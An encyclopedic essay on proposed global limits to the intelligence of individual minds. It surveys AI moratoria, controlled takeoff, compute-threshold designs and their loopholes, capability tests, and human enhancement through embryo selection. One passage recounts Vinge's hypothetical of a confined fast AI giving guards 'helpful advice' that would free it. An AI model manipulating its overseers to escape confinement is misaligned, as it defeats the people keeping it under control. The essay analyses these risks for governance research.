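# Limiting the intelligence of individual minds: global moratoria and controlled takeoff

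## What it means to limit the intelligence of individual minds

A limit on the intelligence of individual minds is a proposed rule, binding in every country, on how capable any one mind may become, whether that mind is an AI system or, in the broadest version, a person who has used gene editing or a brain implant to think better. Such a rule needs a maximum level of capability (or a measurable proxy for it), a way to detect who has exceeded it, and an authority that can inspect a suspect project and shut it down. States could police one another by treaty, probably by more than one, without creating a world government. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts all these provisions in a single text but expects that in practice several treaties would split the work.

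A halt stops all work on more capable AI until the world meets stated conditions. A permanent ban has no conditions and no end. A controlled takeoff lets AI go on improving, slowly, in steps that an agreed authority or group of states must permit first. ("Takeoff" is the field's word for the stretch in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes halting dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without the risk of extinction, war or misuse. People would keep the AI applications they already have. The paper defines superintelligence roughly as most of the field does, as an AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's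 *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a controlled takeoff in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its writers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. Both of these limits are temporary, and permanent bans appear mainly in fiction.

### Individual and collective intelligence

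Individual intelligence is the range and level of cognitive tasks that one person or one AI system can do. A group's collective intelligence can rise while the individual intelligence of its members stays the same. Suppose a research institute with two hundred scientists produces fifty useful results a year. A new director cuts the committees, closes several duplicate projects, and seats the chemists beside the statisticians, who used to take two weeks to answer their emails. Two years later the institute produces a hundred results a year, though each scientist working alone would do about as well on a hard problem as before.

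The design still lets groups become more capable by organising themselves better. Preventing this would mean policing schools, companies, scientific journals and parliaments, since nearly any improvement in how people organise themselves has that effect. The reasoning is also that better organisation is less dangerous, because a reorganised institute still consists of minds whose limits everyone knows from experience, it changes only as fast as people can meet and hire, and its director can undo a reform that goes wrong. People who give up some machine intelligence would also want to make up for the loss, and better organisation is one way to do so.

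An institute full of people is easy to tell apart from a single mind, but the distinction is much less clear for machines. Suppose the rules allow an AI system of a certain ability, and a company runs a thousand copies of it that work on one problem and instantly share everything they learn. It is unclear whether the copies are a well-run institute or a single mind larger than the rules allow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) treated a team with good enough software as a "combination organism", and listed large computer networks, together with their users, among the things that might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. He expected the most advanced minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Counting individuals would then lose much of its meaning. A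 rule for machines therefore has to cover how many copies may run together and how closely they may be coupled, as well as how able each one is.

Speed raises a similar puzzle. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs very fast and "strong superhumanity" for a qualitatively better mind. A dog's mind running at very high speed, he remarked, might live through a thousand years without one human insight. A limit on the kind of problem a mind can solve would allow the fast human-level mind. But Vinge thought such a mind dangerous even in confinement, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

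### The self-improvement loop

The case for singling out individual minds, even though organisations have more power than any person, goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are. Its successor would be better still, and Good argued that this process would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human ability far behind.

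Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, traces a version of the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and a precursor to lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann's version includes a threshold that short retellings of Good tend to omit. He argued that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones.

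Simple arithmetic shows why the threshold matters. Suppose the first self-designed improvement adds one unit of ability, and each later generation adds *r* times what the previous one added. The total gain is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …. If *r* is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*), which is two units when *r* is one half. If *r* is 1, each generation adds as much as the last. If *r* is above 1, each generation adds more than the last, and the total grows without limit until something external, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. Good's argument establishes that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people do, but not that *r* stays above 1, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the designer's ability. Much of the disagreement over how urgent a limit is stems from uncertainty about whether *r* would stay above 1.

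An institute can also reform itself, and a better-run institute may be better at reform. But its people limit what it can think of, and each round of reform takes months or years. Good's readers worry about a loop in which the designer itself improves, and Vinge expected each round to take less time than the one before. Current proposals explicitly target this process. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting the *AI 2040* plan to a general audience, describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions.

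Vinge also noticed that the first mind in the loop need not be a machine. He named four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: computers, networks, interfaces so close that user and computer count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. An engineer with an enhanced brain could design a better enhancement, which would start the loop. Vinge thought that amplifying people was probably easier than building pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." He had hoped it would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, partly because a reviewer had pointed out that enhanced individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and partly because people carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. This is the reason to frame the rule around minds in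 general, at least in principle.

Neither Good nor Vinge concluded that governments should impose a limit. Good opened his abstract with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he wanted one soon, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought Good had passed over the disturbing implication that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, but he did not believe prohibition would work. He argued that advances in automation give such a great advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first." Muehlhauser records a similar argument from 1966, when a writer named Cade predicted that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would dominate the others, so somebody was bound to build one. Any worldwide limit has to overcome this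 objection, and a limit in one country alone would not answer it.

### Training, running and compute

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) compares reading these numbers to looking inside a brain for its thoughts. An inspector cannot tell from the weights how intelligent a system is. Most proposals to limit machine intelligence therefore limit something that goes into making the system, above all compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres.

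Training is the process that sets the weights. A computer feeds the network a piece of data, compares the output with the right answer, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Running the model, also called inference, uses the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks without changing them. The unit of computation for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. People often write both as "FLOPS", which makes them easy to confuse.

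A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × *N* FLOP per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 475 years, while ten thousand such chips would need seventeen days. Because a large training run needs so many chips, it is hard to do on a small scale, and enforcers trying to find one start by looking for chips.

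Once training ends, generating each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the same ten thousand chips could in theory produce 20 million tokens a second, enough to run two million copies of the model at ten tokens a second each. Real data centres fall short of that, because moving data in and out of memory slows running a model more than it slows training. Even if the real number of copies is much lower, whoever can train such a model can also run enough copies to staff a very large institute, and the weights are a file that a thief can copy.

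Two things complicate any limit set in FLOP. Many models give better answers when they use more compute on a question, so ability does not depend on training alone. Researchers also keep finding ways to produce a more capable model with the same compute (algorithmic progress), so a fixed number of FLOP permits more intelligence over time.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The first and most drastic version dates from 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler warned that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy every one of them. His essay is the first entry in Muehlhauser's timeline. Frank Herbert later turned the idea into a law in his novel *Dune*, which bans building a machine in the likeness of a human mind. Vinge had that law in mind when he wrote that bans do not work.

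Donald Michie's version was far milder and closer to what people now propose. Michie, a former geneticist, established AI research in Britain almost single-handedly, according to the British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence*. He was also one of the few people in his field who discussed its social consequences early. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) recounts a 1972 meeting at Lake Como where ten researchers, including Michie, took contradictory approaches to the question. His remark on stopping research probably dates from the mid-1970s, since he refers in it to a British pause on genetic engineering as recent. The Medical Research Council had backed a six-month moratorium on one area of that work, for fear that an experiment might release a new and virulent micro-organism, while experts studied the danger and drew up safeguards. Michie thought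 machine intelligence might one day raise concerns of the same kind, and if it did he would "certainly support such a 'holding operation'". This is a halt in the strict sense, because researchers would stop work in a bounded field for a specific reason and there would be work to do in the meantime.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in a 2000 magazine essay. He argued that humanity should give up pursuing certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves beyond anyone's control. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested using a machine as the enforcer. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to surveillance systems around the world. It would hold back more powerful AI and other dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. Its makers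 would build in a strong inhibition against rapidly raising its own intelligence and a requirement to hand over control eventually. Goertzel's proposal therefore includes a capability limit, but the enforcer is itself above human level, so somebody would have to solve much of the safety problem before switching it on.

The fullest description of a working regime is fictional. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* presents parts of a story he wrote for a contest to imagine a good future with advanced AI. (According to *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast by the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, the entry was called "Peace Through Prophecy", was made by Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, and came second. The podcast does not endorse its ideas.) In 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to each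 other's manoeuvres until the United States and China each believe, for about a day, that the other is invading. This scare leads to a treaty in 2040, the Delhi Accords. Governments nationalise the leading laboratories and merge them into one international project on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. They take over chip factories and supercomputers, under controls modelled on those for uranium and long-range missiles, and suppress advanced research outside the project. They also cap the pace of economic growth.

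By 2045 the public can use AI of near-human ability through a controlled connection, while the hardware and source code stay under guard. A few systems slightly above human level work on medicine and AI safety under strict capacity limits. The most advanced designs never leave secure laboratories. The Accords are a tightly restricted form of controlled takeoff, since they are provisional and meant to help people eventually build safe superintelligence.

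In Wagner's story, collective intelligence is what makes a treaty possible. Governments spend the 2020s and 2030s competing to run themselves better, using prediction markets (in which traders bet on whether a law will help) and AI tools for judging policy. These improved governments recognise the danger and manage to agree on a treaty. The contest required a peaceful and prosperous ending, and the treaty happens to come a few years before anyone discovers a truly superhuman design. Wagner writes that he doubts we will be so lucky.

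None of the Accords' provisions, as he lists them, limits human intelligence. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues and the slowdown in *AI 2040* also apply only to AI. Joy comes closest to covering both humans and AI, since he listed genetics alongside robotics, but he wanted people to abandon dangerous lines of research and did not propose a single limit on the intelligence of all minds, biological or artificial. Some less well-known proposal may include such a limit, but none of these does. The part of the design that limits human intelligence rests on separate arguments about enhancement and genome editing.

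## Where to draw the line for machines

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI training by the ability of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict that ability before training. Compute is easier to predict because a developer chooses the size of the network and the amount of data in advance, and those two numbers give a good estimate of the FLOP the run will take. Afterwards, an inspector can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their sustained speed and the time they ran. For instance, a thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

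Scaling laws connect compute to ability. They describe how models make fewer errors when they get more compute, with data and weights to match. The laws predict average error well but particular skills badly, so a developer can be fairly sure that the next model will be better without knowing whether it will be able to, say, run a cyberattack unaided. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A rule based on compute can go wrong at either step, since a well-made small model may be more able than a badly made large one, and a very able model may be harmless.

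Still, a compute limit lets an authority refuse permission before a dangerous system exists. Once the system is finished, its makers have a strong incentive to use it, and others have one to steal it. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then have to control what people run on their chips as well as what they train, which requires more invasive monitoring. They compare their limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit is crude, but it is harder to dispute than a phrase like "dangerously large".

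### The proposed numbers

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, has written two of the proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) is a draft treaty with a "moratorium threshold" at 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower "danger threshold" above which developers must follow safety rules. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), which he first wrote for Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, has the same two tiers but gives no number for the lower one. It also exempts a single international research project from the ban.

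| Proposal | Supervision starts at | Ban starts above | Limit on running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of models older than the agreement) | no fixed figure |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Miotti, policy paper | no figure | 10²⁴ FLOP | none |
| Miotti, draft treaty | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | none |

Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the figures for real models are outsiders' estimates. The research group Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about twenty times a limit of 10²⁴ for GPT-4 and five hundred times for Grok 4. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that people considered cheap to train, exceeded that limit, at about 3 × 10²⁴. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed all three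 models. No one had yet used that much when he proposed it in early 2025.

The highest and lowest bans differ by a factor of a thousand because they have different purposes. Aguirre wants his cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and he leaves weaker systems to licences and the courts. He accepts that a compute cap would have to be quite low to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before AI can automate AI research. Since nobody knows what scale of training would produce such a system, they think setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low, and they leave room for better methods.

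The three bans at 10²⁴ also differ in what they forbid. Scher and colleagues restrict only new training, so people could go on using existing models of any size. Miotti's draft treaty also forbids states to allow the "possession and use" of systems above the threshold. Read literally, this would mean switching off GPT-4 and everything after it. The two texts also count FLOP differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations, which are less precise and faster, or take the raw total if that is higher.

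### How a fixed limit erodes

If researchers find ways each year to reach the same ability with a third of the compute, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce what 10²⁴ × 3*ᵗ* FLOP would produce today. After five years the multiplier is 243, so a developer who stays exactly at the limit can build what now takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the estimate for Grok 4. If efficiency instead improves sixfold each year, the multiplier is 7,776, and the same legal run is equivalent to 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, nearly eight times Aguirre's cap.

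The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. This interval is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year, so a sixfold rate is slightly above that range. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found a 2.5-fold yearly improvement. Both studies measure past progress, and Ho and colleagues judged models by how well they predict text, which is quite different from the ability to do research.

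Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which an average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Steady threefold progress each year would give governments plenty of warning that the limit was failing, but another invention on the scale of the transformer might give them very little.

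One answer is to keep lowering the limit so that the ability it allows stays the same. The table shows how the limit would fall over five years, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that sixteen H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after five years | Limit that would hold ability constant | Time to reach that limit on sixteen H100s |
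|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP | about a week |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | three days |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | a little over two hours |

Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose that number as the most anyone may keep without monitoring. If methods improve threefold a year, a ban threshold lowered to match reaches their monitoring line of 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. If they improve sixfold, it takes about two and a half. After that, the ban covers training that people can do on unmonitored chips. Falling chip prices make this problem worse. Aguirre cites a finding that the cost of the same chip performance falls by about 30% a year. Combined with threefold annual progress in methods, that would cut the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of roughly 1,400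 in five years.

Lowering the limit therefore gains only a few years unless something also slows the improvement in methods. This is why Scher and colleagues combine their limit with a ban on some AI research. If the ban held progress to 1.2-fold a year, the limit would weaken by a factor of only 2.5 over five years. All the proposals let somebody revise the numbers. Miotti's treaty calls for a review at least once a year, which is fine for steady progress but slow for a jump like the transformer. In an emergency, the technical body in Scher and colleagues' agreement can immediately change a threshold for thirty days.

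### Copies, thinking time and borrowed ability

Training limits do little to restrict how people use a finished model. Suppose a thousand copies of a permitted model with 100 billion weights each produce ten tokens a second. Every token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so together the copies need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rated output of about two H100s. No training limit covers this, and Aguirre's limit on running models is so high that fifty million such copies could work together before reaching it. His cap would restrain a few enormous models that run very fast, but would hardly affect a large group of smaller ones.

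Aguirre does offer a way to decide when copies count as one system. He traces every computation that could have changed a given output and adds them all up. If a thousand copies answer a thousand strangers, no answer depends on the other conversations, so each copy counts separately. If the copies pass each other notes, each answer depends on the work of the rest, so the total covers all of them. The tracing stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. An institute whose human staff rework what the machines produce would then count as many small systems, while one that lets the machines talk among themselves would count as one large system. That seems a sensible place to divide a group from a single mind, although inspectors would have to judge which changes are significant, and just clicking "approve" presumably would not count.

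Longer thinking is harder to deal with. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold might match models above it if given enough compute for each question. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its usual running compute might not be able to use most of it well without a good deal of new research. But the paper also reproduces results from ARC Prize, an organisation that sets reasoning puzzles for AI, in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in running compute.

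A rule could count thinking time as well as training, but then the same model would be legal when it answers briefly and illegal when someone lets it work on a problem for a month. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a second, lower threshold might make this approach workable. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP instead covers all the compute behind an output, including training. A model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could use as much again on a single answer, which would take about 58 days at the highest speed he allows. Scher and colleagues do not count thinking time. They rely on existing models being too weak for running them to advance superintelligence much. They judged this to be the case in August 2025, but warn that the judgement becomes less safe the longer AI improves before an agreement.

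*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that improving an existing model through further training usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. Scher and colleagues set a special limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models older than the agreement, because many of these are bigger than their ban allows and their developers have published the weights. Governments cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but they can stop anyone from changing them much. One per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 3 × 10²² FLOP, so further training on that scale would be legal with approval. The same percentage for a model of GPT-4's size would exceed the limit. The draft applies this limit to each run, and a working version would have to specify whether several smaller runs count together. Aguirre adds all later training to the original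 total.

A large model can also teach a small one through distillation. The large model writes answers, sometimes millions of them, and the small one learns to imitate them, using a fraction of the compute that trained its teacher. Suppose training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the teacher and 5 × 10²³ for the student. Scher and colleagues' draft counts only the student's own compute, which puts it below the ban's threshold, though it needs approval and inspectors see its training data first. Aguirre adds the teacher's compute, for a total of 3.5 × 10²⁴, which would put the student over Scher and colleagues' limit. Aguirre's method is better in principle, since a halt leaves plenty of large old models that could act as teachers, but it is hard to apply to text from the open internet, where nobody has labelled which sentences a model wrote.

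Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that extra thinking time, further training and reuse of older models can replace anything from a modest share of a training run to more than 99% of it. They recommend that lawmakers count all three.

### The case against compute thresholds

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the AI researcher Sara Hooker. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that thresholds written into law are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Many techniques that improve a model add nothing to its training FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵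 FLOP, and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter worried that companies may design models to fall just below that number without making them any safer.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models as budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before. So many models may be more than regulators can handle. Raising the threshold would reduce their workload, but better methods are a reason to lower it, so no single number suits a government worried about both.

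In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that compute thresholds alone are not enough for regulation. They think the question of whether capability thresholds would be better is misguided, because regulators can use both, with compute as a first filter to pick out models worth a closer look. They also see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP of a training run by the efficiency of its methods relative to a base year. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would count as 2.4 × 10²⁶, so a fixed limit on effective compute would allow fewer actual FLOP each year. But an inspector would need to know how efficient the developer's methods are, which is often a trade secret, and estimates of average progress are too uncertain to use instead.

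This defence works better for the laws that Heim and Koessler had in mind than for a worldwide ban. Under those laws, a dangerous model that falls below the threshold misses some extra scrutiny, and the maker of a harmless model above it has to fill in forms. A ban with the wrong threshold would either outlaw something useful or permit what it was meant to prevent. Hooker's objection is strongest against a fixed threshold used alone. None of the proposals in the first table quite fits that description, since their writers expect to revise the numbers and all four also control some systems below the ban. Her point about rapid change still counts against them, because revising the numbers works only while the necessary compute is too large to hide.

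California Governor Gavin Newsom sided with the critics in 2024 when he vetoed a bill that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Pistillo and Villalobos report that he asked in his veto message whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, or on an evaluation of a system's actual risks.

### Limits set by ability

Two of the proposals already contain a ban of that kind. Miotti's treaty prohibits human-level AI, however little compute it takes. Scher and colleagues prohibit superintelligence, which their draft defines for legal purposes as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would still be counting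 FLOP.

Evaluators can test for lesser abilities by giving a model tasks from a dangerous activity, such as parts of a cyberattack, and seeing how far it gets. Several AI companies have promised to take precautions when their models reach certain results. Miotti objects that this approach needs a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and that neither exists. People have regularly found new abilities in a model after millions of users already had access to it. Even a good test therefore establishes only a minimum for what a model can do, which isn't enough to show that the model is within a limit.

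Miotti also thinks such tests put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because development continues until an auditor finds danger. He would require developers to show that any system above the danger threshold is safe, as builders of nuclear reactors must do for their reactors. He admits that AI experts do not currently know how to show this. If applied strictly, his requirement would therefore amount to a second ban, starting at the lower threshold.

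Testing is more useful as an addition to a compute limit. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, whether a training run may begin depends on how much compute it will use. Inspectors can then request copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if they find worrying abilities. Officials can also approve larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, based on the system's purpose rather than its size.

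Aguirre offers the most developed test of ability. He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do and learn many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks. Generality and intelligence correspond to the range and level of individual intelligence. Autonomy is an additional criterion that reflects a worry about what a mind does when nobody is directing it.

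In Aguirre's examples, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at expert level but does only that. GPT-4 is general, but he rates it strong in neither of the other two. His rules get stricter as the properties accumulate:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | nothing | nothing |
| one | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
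| two | registration with a national authority | a safety case and independent audits |
| all three | approval of a safety and security plan | guarantees of bounded risk, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm stays below an agreed level. Aguirre would forbid any system above his compute caps, however it scores. He would also make developers of systems that are strong in all three respects liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault, and he hopes this alone would deter companies from building them.

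The test allows a machine to be far better than any person at folding proteins or playing chess, which a plain limit on intelligence might not. It is also easier to defend to the public than a numerical threshold such as 10^27. Its weakness is that a system's autonomy can change after inspection. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody connects it to software that carries out its suggestions and reports back, which may take a programmer an afternoon. Aguirre means to cover this by including what people could easily make a system do, but a strict reading would put almost every capable general model in the top tier.

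Requiring approval before training raises the same difficulty that led Scher and colleagues to use compute as their measure. To decide which row of the table applies, the authority must know what the system will be able to do, but at that point it has only the developer's forecast and the planned size of the run.

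## Whether the limit should cover human beings

A rule for minds in general would have to apply to people as well as machines. How much it would need to forbid depends on how far and how quickly anyone can raise human intelligence.

### Schooling, drugs, implants and editing

School is the best-tested way to raise IQ scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled dozens of datasets in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) and found that each extra year of education raised scores by about one to five points. (The average score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.) Average scores in rich countries also rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though psychologists disagree about how much of that rise was real ability rather than practice at the kinds of puzzles in the tests.

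Drugs have a smaller effect. In a 2020 review of trials in healthy adults, Roberts and colleagues found that single doses of the stimulants modafinil and methylphenidate improved performance by about a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. That would be two or three points on an IQ scale, and it would last only until the drug wore off.

Brain implants have so far restored abilities that people had lost, and nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning. In 2023, Willett and colleagues described a woman with motor neurone disease whose implant turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

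Genome editing could in theory do far more, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so an editor would have to change a great many at once without damaging anything else. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that this "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo screening, the main alternative to editing, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but geneticists without such an interest also see large technical barriers.

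### Choosing among embryos

That alternative is available now. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one embryo to the womb. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score for intelligence. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out what this could achieve. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

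gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos of one couple and *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For ten draws *E*(*n*) is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 points, which gives 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

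The figure of 7.5 is what we would expect if genes accounted for half the variance in IQ and a perfect score captured all of that half. Siblings share parents, so the genetic variance within a family is only half of that in the population, or a quarter of the total variance in IQ. The square root of a quarter, times IQ's standard deviation of 15, is 7.5. Real scores capture much less of the variance. If a score captures a share *v* of the variance in IQ, then *s* is 15 × √(*v*/2), which gives the gains below.

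| Share of variance captured | Where the share comes from | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | published scores around 2022 | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 14% | estimated ceiling, from a 2022 study of siblings | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 19% | claim by the company Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 50% | perfect prediction | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The first row roughly agrees with a 2019 study by Karavani, Carmi and colleagues, who simulated the embryos of real and invented couples. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the top scorer among ten embryos scored about three points above the average. The study took five viable embryos, rather than ten, as typical of an IVF cycle, which gave a gain of about 2.5 points.

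The 5% and 14% figures come from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a sceptical geneticist. It says that selecting from ten embryos with an ideal score could gain at most about six points, while one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by eight points on average. The gain grows slowly as more embryos are created, because *E*(*n*) rises only from 1.54 for ten embryos to 3.24 for a thousand.

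Nucleus announced its new model in September 2026 and promised a gain of 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), 14 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scorers in a batch of ten embryos. The company acknowledges in its white paper that parents who would otherwise have taken an average embryo gain half of that, about seven points. The claimed 19% also conflicts less with the 14% ceiling than it appears to, because Nucleus adjusted its figure upwards to allow for random error in the short reasoning test it used. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the unadjusted figure is between 11% and 12%.

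A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, because its evidence did not establish this. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic embryo screening. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well for people of other ancestries. Seven points is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for now, and three or four is a safer estimate.

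Shulman and Bostrom describe a more powerful but still hypothetical method called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less. If every round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add nearly 58 in two and a half years, although the real total would be lower because each round of selection leaves less genetic variation for the next. The resulting children would be less closely related to the people raising them, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. Nobody has yet produced a working human egg or sperm cell from stem cells.

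### How slowly people change

Any child conceived with these methods still has to grow up. Someone born in 2027 after embryo selection would turn 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. By comparison, the estimated compute used to train leading AI models rose about 25-fold in the two years between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

Even universal embryo selection would change the population gradually. If all parents chose the best of ten embryos using a perfect genetic score, and a generation took 28 years, average IQ would rise by about 0.4 points a year. Average IQ scores rose by about 0.3 points a year in the twentieth century, and no government treated this as an emergency. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* forecasts significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, with larger effects if generations of selection accumulate or if eggs and sperm made from stem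 cells become available.

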